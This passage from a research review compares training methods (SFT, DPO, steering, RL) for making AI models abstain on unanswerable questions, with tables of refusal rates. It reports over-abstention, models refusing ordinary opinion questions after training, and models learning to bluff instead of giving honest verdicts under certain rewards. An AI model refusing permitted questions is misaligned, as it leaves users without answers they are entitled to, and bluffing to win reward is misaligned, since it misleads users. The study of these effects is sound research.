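The table shows how often the models refused to answer 900 test questions when they were not instructed to refuse. The figure in brackets is the share of all responses that both refused and attempted an answer.

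| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% (2%) | 27% (2%) | 35% (2%) |
| SFT | 88% (28%) | 90% (17%) | 95% (18%) |
| ORPO | 84% (33%) | 87% (13%) | 94% (22%) |
| DPO | 40% (2%) | 31% (1%) | 89% (24%) |
| SimPO | 20% (3%) | 28% (2%) | 39% (3%) |

SFT and ORPO, the two methods that include imitation, sharply raised refusal in all three models, while DPO did so only in Qwen. The paper doesn't explain why, but a training setting that suits one model may be too weak for another.

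The mixed responses make the high rates less impressive. InternVL3-2B refused 84% of the questions after ORPO, but a third of all its responses were mixed, so it may have cleanly refused as few as 51% of them.

The models also learned to decline questions of opinion. About a third of the test questions are subjective or philosophical, and Qwen refused 6% of those before training. After SFT it answered only 46 of all 900 test questions, so it must have refused at least 85% of the subjective ones. A user who asks whether a scene looks peaceful probably doesn't want to be told that the evidence is insufficient.

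Suresh and colleagues checked for over-abstention by asking each trained model to describe the 176 test images. None refused. Accuracy on MMMU, the university-level exam, changed by at most 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Both checks could miss over-abstention, because a model that declined every specific question about a photo could still describe it, and exam questions look quite different from the training data. The researchers acknowledge that they have no matched answerable questions. A harder check would ask for the milk's expiry date in a photo where it is small but legible.

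They also tried activation steering, which changes no weights. They took the average activation on questions a model naturally refused, subtracted the average on those it answered, and added a multiple of the difference at one layer while the model replied. Refusal rose by 1.1 to 15.1 points across three models and seven prompts, and by 4.4 to 8.0 points with no instruction. Steering with a random direction or one computed from shuffled labels had no clear effect.

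Steering therefore provides causal evidence, which a probe does not, but for a different signal. The steering direction comes from the model's own refusals rather than from labels of which questions have answers, so steering may make the model more likely to refuse in general.

### Comparison with reward-based training

Liang and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of cheap and expensive remedies, although their 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, takes only text:

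| Method | Abstention recall | Answerable questions: abstains | Answerable questions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| SFT | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Extended SFT | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| SFT, then RL (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Putting five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them an abstention, raised abstention recall as much as SFT did. This method isn't reliable, though, because it left the 7B version of the model at about 46% recall.

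Extended SFT also trained the model on worked solutions to the RL questions, written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The resulting model separated answerable from unanswerable questions slightly better than the RL model did, with abstention and answerable recall adding up to 154% compared with 148%. But it was less accurate on the answerable questions it attempted, getting 62% right compared with 72% after RL.

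RL also did better than SFT in a study of search agents, text models that look things up before they answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on search transcripts, 10% to 30% of which ended in a refusal. The trained models refused only 11% to 13% of questions, however many refusals the data contained. With 10% refusals in the data, the model got 59.3% of its attempted answers right and answered 52.5% of all questions correctly. With RL that gave a larger abstention reward on questions the model usually failed, those figures were 66.2% and 52.9%. The RL model had also gone through an SFT stage first, so it had more training.

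The methods differ in what they need and in what they risk:

| Method | Labels needed | Transfer | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | The model's own replies, sorted into answers and refusals | Works across prompts, untested on other benchmarks | None on image descriptions |
| SFT | Written responses to both kinds of question | Poor in the one direct test with images | 2% to 19% on VAD-R, depending on response style |
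| Rep2Act | Written responses with A or U labels | Near chance on two other sets | 13% on VAD-R |
| RL with labelled unanswerable questions | An answer key that accepts abstention | Better than SFT in the same test | Depends on the mix and any penalty |
| RL with a ternary reward | An ordinary answer key | Hardly tested with images | Depends on the penalty for errors |

Yang and colleagues tested transfer directly in their absent-object experiment, where RC-GRPO's rejections carried over to another dataset far better than SFT's. They argue that SFT suits this task badly because it penalizes any difference from the reference text. A box that is off by one pixel counts as an error even though it marks the same object. This helps explain why SFT made the model worse at finding objects that were present, but it doesn't explain why the rejections transferred poorly.

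SFT takes much less compute than DPO or GRPO. SFT runs by Suresh and colleagues took 30 to 75 minutes on 48-gigabyte hardware, while DPO took up to four hours. GRPO also has to generate a group of responses to every question. A developer who needs abstention on one narrow kind of image could reasonably start with a prompt, then try SFT on a balanced mix, and turn to RL if the result doesn't transfer or the model loses too many correct answers.

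### Does abstention survive later RL?

A developer might teach a model to abstain with SFT, then run ordinary reasoning RL to improve its math. No published VLM study seems to have tested this sequence with a reward that never gives credit for abstaining. Results from text models suggest that most of the abstention would disappear.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tracked abstention in Tülu, a text model built on Llama 3.1, through SFT, DPO and then RL on mathematics and checkable instructions. Abstention recall fell after RL, but on questions with missing context the sharp drop came earlier, during SFT.

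Liang and colleagues report a much larger drop. Abstention recall was 51.9% after SFT alone, but 4.4% in the version whose RL stage had no unanswerable questions. If that version began from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, as the paper implies, RL on answerable questions removed nearly all the abstention that SFT had taught.

However, their reward penalized abstention more than an outcome reward does, because it gave −1 for abstaining on an answerable question. In the group of eight rollouts on the unreadable clock, with two right, four wrong and two abstaining, each abstention gets an advantage of −1.41 under their reward and −0.58 under an outcome reward. Their reward also discourages abstention when no rollout is right, which an outcome reward doesn't. Abstention would probably decline more slowly under an outcome reward.

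Training a VLM only on answerable questions could also change its replies to unanswerable ones, leading it to treat every question as answerable. Bottman and Oblomkov found similar effects with logic puzzles and code. Before RL, an update on one kind of puzzle shifted a model's verdict on the other kind about as much as on puzzles of the same kind, as if training moved a single bias that all the puzzles shared. In a separate run, they trained a 3-billion-parameter code model only on buggy programs. Within 30 steps, the share of correct programs that it called correct fell from 80% to 0%.

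Running SFT before RL can also suppress abstention. When Zhang and colleagues began with SFT on transcripts that all ended in answers, the model refused nothing. They then ran RL with a binary reward and made 30% of the questions unanswerable, but the refusal rate reached only 1.8%. The same RL without the SFT stage produced a refusal rate of 52.2%, which was far too high. SFT had apparently removed the abstentions that RL needed to reinforce.

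A model can keep abstaining after RL that still rewards abstention. Yang and colleagues followed SFT with GRPO that still rewarded "none" for absent objects, and the model rejected such objects almost as often after GRPO as after SFT alone.

The reward may not have to stay as favorable to abstention as it was at the start of training. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward that was given only for verdicts with valid proof, then switched to one that made bluffing more attractive. The model stayed at least 67% honest for 160 steps in all three runs, while models trained under the second reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40. Honest verdicts were still rewarded after the switch, though, so the result gives no reason to expect abstention to persist without any reward.

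The safest plan is therefore to keep some unanswerable questions in every later RL stage, reward abstention on them, and measure abstention recall at several checkpoints. If recall declines, a probe fitted before RL can help diagnose why. If the probe still separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the model may need retraining only in how it responds. The tester should compare AUROC instead of reusing the old cut-off, because in the collapsed logic models it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusion didn't follow.
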